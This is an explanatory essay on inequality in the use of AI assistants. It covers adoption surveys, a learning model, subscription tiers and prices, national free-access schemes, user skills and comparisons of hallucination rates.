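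A more serious problem is that graduates made up 69 percent of the sample but are only about 15 percent of the Italian population. The researchers checked their results by weighting for gender, age and region, but not for education. The 80 percent overall rate of use is surely too high for Italy as a whole. I expect the 40.5 percent figure is too low, because people who find chatbots too difficult are also unlikely to come across and finish an online survey about them.

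### When refusing is a disadvantage

Savoldi and colleagues think that many deliberate non-users have made a reasonable choice. They cite American research suggesting that chatbots suit the tasks of current users, such as writing and coding, better than the things non-users care about, such as planning care for a relative or running a household. If companies improve their products by studying existing users' conversations, the products may become even less relevant to everyone else.

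People who have never tried an assistant may misjudge what it can do for them. Three-quarters of the Italian non-users had no training in AI or language technology. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 after it made up a few facts may also be judging a product that has since changed a lot.

Even an informed refusal to use AI can put a person at a disadvantage. Yegg compares avoiding AI to avoiding meat, which works well for a retired person who can still telephone the pension office, but less well for an office worker whose employer sets deadlines assuming that everyone uses an assistant. The disadvantage can also grow even if the person's views stay the same, for instance if the pension office closes its telephone line.

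Some evidence exaggerates what people lose by not using AI. Lee cites an analysis by the consultancy PwC of more than a billion job advertisements in 27 countries, in which jobs requiring specific AI skills offered 62 percent higher pay on average. Those jobs differ from others in many ways, so the figure doesn't measure what a bookkeeper loses by ignoring ChatGPT.

A refusal seems reasonable when the person knows roughly what they are turning down, can manage without it, and accepts the drawbacks. Few of the surveys can separate reasonable refusals from harmful ones on this basis, because they record how interested people say they are, not what people know about AI assistants or lose by not using them.

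### Danish workers who expected to save time

Perceived usefulness hardly predicted use of ChatGPT in one large survey, although it sounds like the most important motive. Between November 2023 and January 2024, a year after ChatGPT's launch, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard invited 100,000 Danish workers to answer questions about it. They chose 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could plausibly speed up the work, including teaching, accounting, journalism and software development. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), they analyse about 18,000 complete responses, which they linked to official records of earnings and work history.

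Nearly all the workers had heard of ChatGPT, and 41 percent had used it for work. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used it for work than men in the same occupation. The gap shrank to 14 points after the researchers accounted for age, experience, earnings and wealth, and to 12 when they also compared people at the same workplace with similar tasks, so most of it did not come from women having different jobs. These figures describe early adoption, and Lee notes that American men and women now use chatbots at about the same rate.

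Income mattered much less. Among otherwise similar workers, those who earned twice as much were only about 6 percentage points more likely to use ChatGPT. Younger and less experienced workers also used it more, although they tend to earn less. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence on pay. The researchers also measured who used ChatGPT, not who became better off.

Workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks. Women and men expected similar time savings for a typical worker, though women were less certain of their estimates. Even when workers believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only 23 percent planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks.

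Humlum and Vestergaard asked the others why not. The most common answers were that they needed training (42 percent) and that their employer restricted use (36 percent). Fewer than 9 percent said they feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. The obstacles varied a lot by job:

- Financial advisers and lawyers, who handle sensitive information, more often faced employer restrictions.
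- Teachers more often said they needed training, while software developers seldom did.
- Journalists and teachers also resisted ChatGPT because it made their work less enjoyable.
- Customer service workers feared being replaced or becoming dependent on it.

Among women who expected large savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, 45 percent said they needed training. Employer restrictions and confidentiality rules held men back more often. But Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey experiment with 514 Norwegian students in which women responded more strongly than men to a ban on ChatGPT. Norms may also differ between countries. Euronews' *Who uses AI in Europe and where it's still taboo* (2026) links large national differences in use partly to whether people accept AI in education and work, but countries also differ in many other ways.

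When workers say they need training to use ChatGPT, some may mean that they don't want to try it. ChatGPT takes requests in ordinary language, and workers who had tried it were less likely to say they needed training. But some who had tried it still said they did, so the answer can't be only an excuse. Someone who can type a question may still not know how to use the reply in a tax return or a lesson plan.

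As part of the survey, Humlum and Vestergaard ran an experiment in which they showed a random group of workers experts' estimates of the time savings in their own tasks. These workers changed their beliefs, and the change was still there two weeks later. Their plans to use ChatGPT barely changed, and their actual use did not change. Two weeks may be too short to get an employer's permission or find a course. Still, the result counts against campaigns that only tell people how useful AI is.

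Workers who had used ChatGPT and those who had not gave similar estimates of its usefulness, but past users were much more likely to plan to use it. Past users thought it could halve their time in 33 percent of their tasks, and those who had never used it said 31 percent. When they expected it to halve the time for a task, 36 percent of past users planned to use it, compared with only 3 percent of those who had never used it.

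### Learning an assistant's value by trying it

Past users may have been keener from the start, but trying an assistant could also make people want to use it again. In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) modeled this process using the browsing records of 11,752 Americans from the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 to May 2023. They fitted the model to the 1,344 people who used ChatGPT at least twice and studied how often those people chose it over Google or Bing.

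In the model, each person has an estimate m of how valuable ChatGPT is to them, and a variance σ² that measures how unsure they are. Each use gives them a new experience s, which reflects the true value plus some luck. The variance of that luck, or noise, is τ². The person then combines the old estimate with the new experience, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

new m = (m/σ² + s/τ²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

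new σ² = 1 ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

The full version adds a term for every use in a day and for every news article about ChatGPT that the person opens. If m is the person's estimate of ChatGPT's value and c is the value of a search engine, which people already know, the chance of choosing ChatGPT next time is eᵐ ÷ (eᵐ + eᶜ). A person with a low estimate seldom chooses ChatGPT, so they get few new experiences that could correct it.

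A "utility divide" is a difference in the true value people get from each use of an AI assistant, compared with a search engine. A "learning divide" is a difference in how quickly their estimates approach that value. People with noisier experiences learn more slowly.

| Characteristic | Value per use, compared with search | Speed of learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some college education | Lower | Faster |
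| White | Lower | Faster |
| Larger share of searches in English | Lower | Faster |
| Male | Higher | Faster |
| Job more exposed to language models | Higher | Faster |
| Older | Lower | Slower |

In the first three rows, people without college education, non-white people and people who search less in English gained more from each use of ChatGPT but took longer to discover this. Ma and colleagues suggest that search engines serve these users less well, so an assistant that answers in plain language is a bigger improvement for them. That would make ChatGPT an equalizer for people who keep using it, but some people in these groups learn its value too slowly to get that far.

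The researchers infer "value" in this model from how often people end up choosing ChatGPT over a search engine, not from better answers or higher pay. Their users were also an unusual group, since only about one in nine people in the full sample had used ChatGPT twice. People without a college education who tried it in its first months may have little in common with those who still haven't.

The learning divide is also less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers treated age as a continuous number rather than three groups, the difference in learning by education nearly vanished and the difference by English reversed. The largest difference in learning speed is unrelated to demographics. It is between two hidden classes that the model infers from people's behaviour. The slower class, about a fifth of users, has 42 times as much noise in its experiences as the faster class. By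 comparison, college education reduces the noise by only 24 percent.

The two classes differ in how many uses it takes before experience counts as much as the initial guess. This number is τ² divided by the starting σ². For a young non-white woman without college education, with no searches in English and no job exposure to language models, the published estimates give about 3 uses in the faster class and about 120 in the slower one. The second number rises above 3,000 under a different assumption about how unsure people were at the start, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

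Slow learning matters because it can lead to what Ma and colleagues call a "belief trap". A few bad early answers lower a person's estimate of ChatGPT's value, so the person goes back to searching and never tests whether the low estimate is right. The researchers simulated 10,000 paths for a slow learner and for a fast one, and counted a person as trapped if, after a year, the chance of choosing ChatGPT was below 1 percent of what its true value would justify. The slow learner fell into the trap substantially more often, even when the researchers set the same true value for both.

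In simulations of possible remedies, 200 to 400 practice uses at the start brought the slow learner's risk down to about the fast learner's. Reading news about AI at the average rate would have taken two to four years to do the same. This agrees with the Danish experiment, in which information changed beliefs but not use.

These simulations probably overstate the danger for most people. The slow learner has nearly every disadvantage in the model, and the fast learner has nearly every advantage. The simulated users also never try ChatGPT to find out whether it has improved, as a curious person might. The model assumes a fixed product, while real assistants have improved since 2023. But the model also leaves out people who have never tried ChatGPT and so have no experience to learn from.

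The Danish results fit the model only in part. Workers who had never used ChatGPT already believed it would save them time, so a low estimate of its value did not hold them back. Perhaps a general belief that ChatGPT saves time is different from having seen it save an hour on one's own work. The Italian survey is consistent with this, since each additional language technology a person had used, such as machine translation or a voice assistant, was associated with 86 percent higher odds of using a chatbot. However, keen people may simply try more things, and neither survey can rule this out.

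If motivation develops through use, which complicates van Dijk's order, a non-user's lack of interest is a poor guide to what that person would want after a month of practice. Free access could help by letting people try an assistant without paying, but a bad first try could also put them off for years. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest giving disadvantaged users training and subsidised access to better models, which make fewer mistakes. Both remedies depend on people agreeing to take part. The slow learner in the simulation completes hundreds of practice uses, but the Italians who had no interest in ever using a chatbot might complete far fewer.

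## Material access: plans, limits and free-access schemes

Someone who wants an AI assistant still has to be able to get one. Material access to an assistant has several layers, most of them conditional in van Dijk's sense. A person needs all of the following:

- a device and connection that can handle the task
- an account in a country that the company serves
- a language in which the assistant works well
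- a free plan, or a paid one and a way to pay for it
- an allowance of use that hasn't run out
- a model and tools good enough for the task, which depend on the plan

Two people can both tell a survey that they use ChatGPT and still be using very different products.

### Devices, countries and languages

A phone is enough for ordinary chat, but not for everything an assistant can do. OpenAI's tool for longer jobs, Work, can research a question, read the person's files and produce a spreadsheet or report. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reports that people can control these jobs from the ChatGPT app on a phone. But Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported in August that free accounts could use Work only through the desktop app, which requires a computer. People who can't afford a subscription are probably more likely to own only a phone, so physical access still matters for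 them.

ChatGPT works only in the countries and territories on OpenAI's list, and some features are available in fewer places, which can exclude rich countries as well as poor ones. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, for its most expensive personal plans. Subscribers to those plans in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not have one at launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Subscribers also need a payment method that OpenAI accepts. In October it started taking MoMo, a Vietnamese mobile wallet, which should help people in Vietnam who have no international bank card.

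Differences between languages are harder to see because they don't appear on a price list. In October OpenAI added voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, which still leaves out most of the world's languages. It also warned that the quality of audio transcripts may vary by language. Language can also affect how long an allowance lasts. From December 2026 OpenAI measures subscribers' heavier use in tokens, the pieces a model splits text into, and the same sentence often takes more tokens in a less common language than in English.

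### What the plans include

Until August 2026 the most visible difference between ChatGPT's plans was the number of messages. New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reported that free users could send the default model 10 messages every five hours before dropping to a weaker one. A $20 subscription allowed 1,280 messages a day. The free limit worked out to at most about 48 a day, so the subscriber's limit was about 27 times as high.

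Those figures are now out of date. In the week of August 10, OpenAI gave free accounts unlimited text chat, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed it in early December, subject to safeguards against abuse. File uploads, image creation and data analysis have separate limits. The plans now differ mainly in which model they provide and how much users can do besides text chat.

The table combines American prices with Mexican prices that Medina (2026) took from OpenAI's site on November 19 and reported in *ChatGPT gratis*. The prices of the three Pro plans come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and the models from its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

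| ChatGPT plan | US, per month | Mexico, per month | Best model in ordinary chat | Other differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | 0 pesos | Luna | Small allowances for files, images and voice; ads in some countries |
| Go | $8 | 110 pesos | Luna | Larger allowances and more memory; ads in some countries |
| Plus | $20 | 399 pesos | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex; no ads |
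| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | From 1,700 pesos | GPT-6 Astra | Much larger allowances; no ads |

Luna is the smallest and cheapest of OpenAI's current models, Sol is more capable, and Astra is the most capable. People who pay for Go therefore get more use of the same model as people on the free plan. They can, for example, paste in about 40 pages of text at once instead of 12, but the assistant is no better at hard problems. The better models start at Plus, which costs 3.6 times as much as Go in Mexico and 2.5 times as much in the United States.

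People can't always easily tell which model they have. OpenAI released GPT-6 in chat to paying users on October 7 and began extending it to free users the next day, but subscribers got the Sol version and free users got Luna. OpenAI calls the free model GPT-6 Luna in its release notes and GPT-5.6 Luna on its help pages. Medina noticed a similar inconsistency between the price page and a help page.

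Free users can also have access to a better model without knowing it. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, gives free accounts Terra, which ranks between Luna and Sol. Someone who doesn't write software has little reason to open Codex, and Axios said that non-coders don't need it.

Subscribers have limits too, and the new ones are hard to predict. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* announced that from December, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would have a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex. Quick chat doesn't count towards it, but harder tasks and stronger models use it up faster. OpenAI expected most users to wait no more often than before. On December 1, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported complaints from Plus subscribers, one of whom had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, a rate that would use up the whole allowance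 in 28 minutes. This shows that a $20 plan can run out in the middle of a job, though one complaint on Reddit is weak evidence about the typical subscriber.

Anthropic also puts its strongest models on its more expensive plans. Fable is the strongest model listed in its Claude plans, followed by Opus, then Sonnet and Haiku.

| Claude plan | Allowance compared with Pro | Opus | Fable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
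| Free | "Limited" | No | No |
| Pro | 1 | Yes | Only with extra credits |
| Max | 5 times | Yes | Up to half the weekly allowance |
| Ultra | 10 times per week, with no five-hour limit | Yes | Up to half the weekly allowance |

Max and Ultra subscribers also get priority when many people are using Claude. A plan's contents can change while someone is paying for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 on your plan* records that in July 2026 the company moved Fable 5 to usage credits, which people buy on top of their subscription. Anthropic gave eligible Pro subscribers a one-time credit but offered no equivalent for the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

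Google also sells subscriptions to Gemini. One woman whom New England Public Media interviewed pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together, which leaves about $20 for Gemini if her ChatGPT plan is Plus. She thinks free AI is good enough for most people. Medina similarly advises using the free plan for two weeks, counting how often a limit gets in the way, and not paying if it happens only once or twice. This is a sensible test of limits on messages and file uploads, but not of model quality, because a person on the free plan never sees the answer that a better model would have given.

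### Who uses AI and who pays in Australia

Most surveys of AI use take place online and so miss the people with the worst access. The Australian Internet Usage Survey runs every two years and includes people who have never been online. It also measures whether people can afford their connection and how well they can use it. In 2024 more than 5,500 adults answered its new questions about generative AI. The sample included large numbers of First Nations people and people in remote areas.

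Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025) report in *Australia is facing an ‘AI divide’, new national survey shows* that 45.6 percent of Australian adults had recently used a generative AI tool. Use varied widely between groups.

| Comparison | Higher group | Lower group | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18 to 34, and 65 to 74 | 69.1% | 15.5% | 4.5 | 54 points |
| Bachelor's degree, and no completed high school | 62.2% | 20.6% | 3.0 | 42 points |
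| Professionals, and machinery operators | 67.9% | 26.7% | 2.5 | 41 points |
| Another language at home, and English only | 58.1% | 40.5% | 1.4 | 18 points |

The first three comparisons fit van Dijk's theory well, since younger, better-educated and professional people were more likely to take up AI. These differences overlap. For example, only 4.2 percent of people who left school in Year 10 had used AI, but many of them are probably old.

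Van Dijk expected software that suits some languages better than others to widen inequality, yet people in Australia who spoke a language other than English at home used AI more. Hegarty and colleagues suggest that AI helps them translate or find information in several languages. They may also be younger or more often students, 78.9 percent of whom used AI. Since they live in Australia, most can presumably also use an assistant in English, so the result doesn't show that assistants work well for someone who speaks only a small language.

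The cost of a subscription can't explain most of these gaps, because ChatGPT had a free plan in 2024. Devices, connections, motivation, skills and work could all contribute. The survey is unusually well suited to separating these causes, but in this article Hegarty and colleagues don't break down AI use by affordability or digital ability. They published the 2024 data in November 2025, after the products had changed a lot.

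Young Australians were also more likely to pay for AI. Among all adults who used AI, 13.6 percent paid for it, or about 6 percent of the adult population. Among users aged 18 to 34, 17.5 percent paid, or about 12 percent of the age group. Young adults were therefore 1.5 times as likely as the average adult to use AI but about twice as likely to pay for it, so figures on use alone understate the gap.

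Only about 3 percent of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures cited by New England Public Media. The institute counts payments by the bank's own customers, so the figure leaves out people whose employer or university pays. This omission matters because, as van Dijk would expect, access can come with a job. An accountant may get a strong model free through work, while a self-employed cleaner would have to pay for it.

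### Cheap old models and expensive new ones

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold drop is much faster than the average rate, which would give a drop of only about 47-fold over 18 months.

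In August 2026 OpenAI removed the cap on free users' text chats and gave them a better model. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, also describes a new "Think" button that gives the free model more time for harder questions. The new default made 62 percent fewer factual errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. For someone who wants to understand a letter from the tax office, an upgrade like this may matter more than anything OpenAI has added to its $200 plan.

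Companies keep putting new models on expensive plans first. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Notebookcheck reported that Plus subscribers could use it in Work and Codex, but only Pro subscribers could use it in ordinary chat. By late November OpenAI offered a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in Work and Codex but not in ordinary chat. Companies increasingly offer their most capable models in tools that carry out tasks, and free users get less access to those tools than to chat.

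Some invented numbers show how the two trends fit together. Suppose a month of an AI service costs $200 to run today, the cost falls 13-fold a year, and the company passes on all the savings. The same service will cost $20 after about 11 months and $8 after about 15. If advertising brings in $1 a month per free user, the company could give the service away after about 25 months. By then, though, the $200 subscriber will have newer models released over those two years.

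Under these assumptions, everyone's assistant improves, but the free user stays about two years behind. If models improve faster each year, being two years behind is a bigger disadvantage in 2028 than it was in 2024. The calculation also leaves out research costs and profit. A company has no duty to pass on its savings, but competition may force it to, and a free plan attracts future subscribers.

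How much delayed access harms people depends on what they use the assistant for. A patient who wants a diagnosis explained loses little if someone else has a better model. But when two freelance designers compete for the same client, the one with the better tools may win the work even if both have improved. Van Dijk's concern with participation covers both cases, but falling costs mostly solve the patient's problem rather than the designers'.

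Free users also can't be sure of getting the next kind of product. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told New England Public Media that OpenAI will probably always offer a free version of ChatGPT. But he didn't promise a free version of its successor, which he expects to be an agent that acts like a personal assistant and may cost too much to offer for free. He said OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers and could have four times as many, though he expects subscribers always to be a minority of users.

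Governments can also restrict access. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes two cases. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

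Withdrawing a top model narrows the gap in access by taking the model away from people who had it, without helping anyone who lacked it. A limited release widens the gap for a while, because a few selected users get the model before everyone else. Neither has much effect on someone who uses a free assistant for everyday questions.

### Free plans, free licences and national schemes

Commercial free plans do more to spread access than any government scheme described here. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* presents advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT free or cheap. Free users also provide data in return, since OpenAI trains its models on their conversations unless they opt out. The company says that advertisers don't influence the answers, but one subscriber told New England Public Media that she researches products on a different service because she worries that they might.

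Free plans give all their users nearly the same access, but not the same access as subscribers. They include no training beyond what the assistant can explain. A public programme can try to improve on this by paying for better products, teaching people to use them, or both.

Universities and employers already buy licences for their members, but a licence doesn't always give them the best model. In workplaces and universities, administrators must turn on GPT-6.1 Sol before anyone can use it in Work or Codex. Two students with the same type of university account can therefore have different models if their administrators chose different settings.

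Since October 2026, OpenAI has also let life science labs at American universities apply for up to 30 free ChatGPT seats for up to 12 months. It decides separately whether to give them access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. The release notes mention no training and give no results for this new scheme. The scheme could help a poor lab, but it is limited to one rich country, and a lab leader has to know about it and apply. Van Dijk's Matthew effect suggests that well-connected labs will apply first.

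South Korea's programme, "AI for All", is much broader. The government chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to offer every citizen free, unlimited use of general-purpose assistants. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* reported in September 2026 that a public test was starting and that the full launch was due by the end of the year. The government is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026 and plans to subsidise running costs from 2027.

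South Korea has about 52 million people, so the 512 chips amount to about one for every 100,000 people. Whether they could support "unlimited" use depends on what people do. If, as a guess, each chip could answer 500 people at once, together they could answer 256,000, or about 0.5 percent of the population. Spread evenly over the day, this would give each person about seven minutes of computer time. That is a lot of ordinary chat, because the computer works only while it is writing an answer. But one agent working for an hour would use more than eight people's daily share. The companies can add chips of their own, and many people won't use the service at all, so the programme may well manage unlimited chat, but unlimited agents would be far more expensive.

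The Korean programme would not provide equal access in the strict sense even if it met all its goals. Its assistants run mainly on Korean models, and people with money can still subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude as well. The programme would raise the minimum that everyone has, which is valuable, but richer people could still have something better. TechRadar describes no training and gives no figures on which groups use the service, though such figures could hardly have existed because the test was only just beginning in September. The TechRadar columnist argues that governments should focus on access and stop promising unlimited chatbots.

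Shah (2026) reports in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* that Estonia's national pilot gives nearly 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 free access to special versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google worked with the country to design these "Socratic" versions, which guide students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Officials had decided that banning chatbots was impractical because students already used them for homework.

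The programme also tries to change lessons. In one English class, students talked to ChatGPT in the role of guests at the 1816 gathering where Mary Shelley conceived *Frankenstein*. Other schools have students do exercises with the chatbot at home and use lesson time for deeper analysis. Shah doesn't describe a separate course to teach students how to use AI, but they still seem to get more support than the children in the American and Peruvian computer trials did.

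Many students use the chatbots to explore topics and find ideas, some try to bypass the restrictions to get direct answers, and a smaller group refuses to use AI. Shah gives no percentages for these groups and doesn't compare students by family income, parents' education, gender or earlier grades. Researchers from Stanford University and OpenAI are studying the effects on reasoning, memory and learning, and in June 2026 they expected their first findings later that year. However, an average effect on learning would not show whether the programme narrowed the gaps between students.

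Measuring that will be difficult. A programme that covers two whole grades leaves few similar students without it for comparison, unless schools started at different times or researchers have good data on earlier classes. Since August 2026, students who find the Socratic version annoying have also been able to send the ordinary ChatGPT unlimited text messages for free, and those with richer parents may have a Plus subscription. Researchers studying the effects of equal access in Estonia will therefore have to record what students use at home as well as what the school gives them.

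## Skills: what a user must still be able to do

Van Dijk argues that skills are a barrier to benefiting from a technology. AI assistants lower part of this barrier a great deal, because anyone with an account can type or say what they want and get a fluent answer within seconds. But users must still be able to notice when that answer is wrong or leaves out the one point that matters.

### The six skills with an assistant

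Van Deursen and van Dijk added communication and content creation to their four internet skills when the web became more social and people began to publish on it themselves (University of Twente, 2026). Van Dijk counts both as content-related skills. The list describes internet skills, so applying it to assistants takes some interpretation.

| Skill | What an assistant removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
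| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational: working the device and program | Most menus and commands | Signing in, attaching a file, saving the result | Choosing a model or tool, deciding what an agent may do |
| Formal: finding one's way around | Following links from site to site | Submitting forms on official websites | Keeping track of what the assistant has seen |
| Information: searching, selecting and judging | Choosing search terms, reading long pages | Judging whether something is true | Checking text that may mix facts with inventions |
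| Communication: dealing with other people online | Spelling, tone and translation | Knowing whom to contact and what to tell them | Explaining one's situation to the assistant without giving away private details |
| Content creation: making text, images and so on | The first draft | Knowing what a good result looks like | Correcting a draft that already reads well |
| Strategic: using the medium to reach a goal | Listing options and steps | Choosing the goal and acting in time | Deciding which tasks to hand over and when not to rely on the answer |

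People who struggle with text may gain the most from an easier way to operate a computer. Van Oosten, Korderijnk and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Competence of Dutch people based on skills, knowledge and performance*, report that people who often need help with reading have less confidence in their digital skills. Someone who needs that help can photograph a letter and have an assistant read it aloud in simpler words, which redesigning a website's menus would not have made possible.

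Older people could gain a lot too. The Dutch laboratory tests suggested that they judge content well once they can operate the medium. In later surveys, van Deursen and van Dijk found that between 2010 and 2013 information skills improved only among people over 65, apparently because they had become better at operating the internet. If that explanation is right, an assistant that handles most of the operation should help older people more than anyone else.

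Users again need some operational skills, in a new form. A free ChatGPT user with a hard question has to know what the "Think" button is for, and someone who wants a finished spreadsheet has to find Work. When an agent asks for permission to open files or send messages, the user has to understand what they are agreeing to.

Besides reducing the need to navigate menus, assistants take over some of the content-related work by searching, summarising and writing. An assistant can now do the party-ranking task from the Dutch tests in a minute, and the participant would only have to notice if it got a party's position wrong. That is much less work, but it may be no easier for someone who doesn't know the parties' positions.

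### Appealing a refused benefit claim

Suppose the local council refuses housing benefit to both Ana and Ben because each has €14,000 in a bank account and the savings limit is €10,000. Both refusals are mistaken, because the rules count only a person's own money and €9,000 in each account belongs to a sister who shares it. Ana and Ben both want to appeal, and they have the same phone, assistant and subscription plan. They differ only in the skills that a user still needs with the assistant or needs because of it.

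Ben types that the council refused his housing benefit because of savings and asks for an appeal letter. The assistant writes a polite, well-organised letter asking the council to reconsider because he can't pay his rent. Ana photographs every page of the decision, mentions that the savings account is shared, and asks what would change the council's mind and what proof it would want. Her letter explains that only €5,000 is hers and lists the bank statements to attach.

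Ana and Ben both operated the assistant without trouble, and both letters read well. But they supplied different context, so only Ana's letter contains the one fact that could win the appeal. Ben can't find the omission by proofreading, because everything in his letter is true.

Checking the assistant's answers then widens the difference. The assistant tells both of them that they have 30 days to appeal. Ana looks at the last page of the decision and finds that she has only 14. Ben doesn't check and posts his letter on day 20, so his appeal would have failed even with the right argument. Ana also asks whether her sister has to sign a statement. The assistant says yes, but when she asks again the next day it says no, so she phones a free advice centre.

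Ben may still be better off with the assistant. Without it, he might not have appealed at all if he finds official letters hard to write, and even a late appeal on weak grounds could lead an official to reopen the file. The assistant has made the two letters much closer in quality, but has done less to equalise the chances of getting the money.

If a better-designed assistant had asked Ben for a photo of the decision and whether anyone else owned part of the savings, his letter would have looked much like Ana's. Users need the skill of supplying context only as long as the product leaves that to them. An agent that submitted the appeal itself might also have met the deadline he missed. But it would probably have asked him to approve the letter first, and he would have approved one that didn't mention his sister.

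### Morisco's argument about evaluation

Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, argues that checking is where the new inequality lies. He starts from the "knowledge gap hypothesis", which the American researchers Tichenor, Donohue and Olien put forward in 1970. They held that when information spreads through a society, people of higher status pick it up faster, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow. Morisco extends this to AI in four steps:

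1. Earlier systems mostly retrieved information that people had written, whereas generative AI produces new text.
2. Many people can now use it without technical knowledge, so access explains less of the difference between them.
3. The text may contain mistakes and omissions and often has no identifiable source, so users have to judge for themselves whether it is plausible.
4. Better-educated people are more likely to question it, and less-educated people are more likely to rely on it directly.

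He concludes that informational inequality moves from access and use to evaluation, but presents no data for this. He acknowledges that education is a simplified explanation and that people may behave differently with different products.

The second step is premature, because fewer than half of Australian adults had recently used generative AI in 2024, and people on different plans still get different models. Ben's first problem, leaving out the shared account, also arose before he had anything to evaluate. Unequal skill at evaluation therefore seems to add to the older inequalities rather than replace them.

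Van Dijk has always included evaluation in information skills, and participants in the Twente tests seldom did it. Assistants change the material that users have to evaluate. A page of search results shows the names of several websites, so a careful reader can choose the council's site over a stranger's blog. An assistant merges its material into one reply in one tone. Many assistants now link to their sources, but users have to open the links to benefit from them.

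The fourth step has some support. In a national survey of 965 American adults, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Knowledge Gap in Artificial Intelligence*, found that people with more education knew more about AI. People who saw more about AI on social media also knew more, but this exposure neither narrowed nor widened the gap between higher and lower status groups. These results support the existence of a knowledge gap more than the claim that information widens it. They also don't show how people treat a particular answer, because someone can know that chatbots make mistakes and still not check.

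Even if Morisco is right about education, the size of the inequality depends on how often assistants make mistakes. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong and d the share of those wrong answers that a user catches. The wrong answers the user acts on are then p × (1 − d) of all answers. Suppose Ana catches 80 percent of wrong answers and Ben catches 30 percent. If 20 in 100 answers are wrong, Ana acts on 4 of them and Ben on 14. If only 5 in 100 are wrong, she acts on 1 and he on 3.5, so the difference falls from 10 answers to 2.5.

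More accurate assistants should therefore shrink the inequality that Morisco describes, even if nobody becomes better at checking. But people may check less when they rarely find a mistake, and they may trust a better assistant with more important tasks, such as finding the deadline for an appeal, where one error can do more harm than a dozen wrong answers about films.

### Wrong answers and refusals

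Assistants differ a lot in how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly rather than declining to answer, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

In October 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so Astra's figure doesn't mean that 59 percent of its answers are wrong.

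The firm's other published figures allow a more useful calculation for three of the models. Its overall score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and guessed wrongly on half of the questions it didn't get right. If x is the share it got right, then x − 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.48, so x is about 0.65. The firm gives the share of right answers directly for the two Gemini models.

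| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers among those given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | About 1 in 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | About 1 in 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | About 1 in 5 |

Which of these models is best depends on the user. Opus gives the most right answers, which suits someone who can pick out the wrong ones. Argon gives fewer right answers but also very few wrong ones. If Ana catches 80 percent of wrong answers and Ben catches 30 percent, as before, Ana would act on about 3 wrong answers from Opus and Ben on about 12, but each would act on fewer than 2 from Argon. Giving everyone the same assistant could therefore favour people who are good at checking, especially if the assistant often guesses.

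These questions are hard (even the best of the three models failed a third of them), so people should see fewer wrong answers in everyday use. The figures also describe expensive models run at high or maximum effort, and free ChatGPT users get neither those models nor that effort. A quiz can't measure omissions like the one in Ben's letter. Even a model that never guessed would have written the same letter, because Ben didn't ask about the account.

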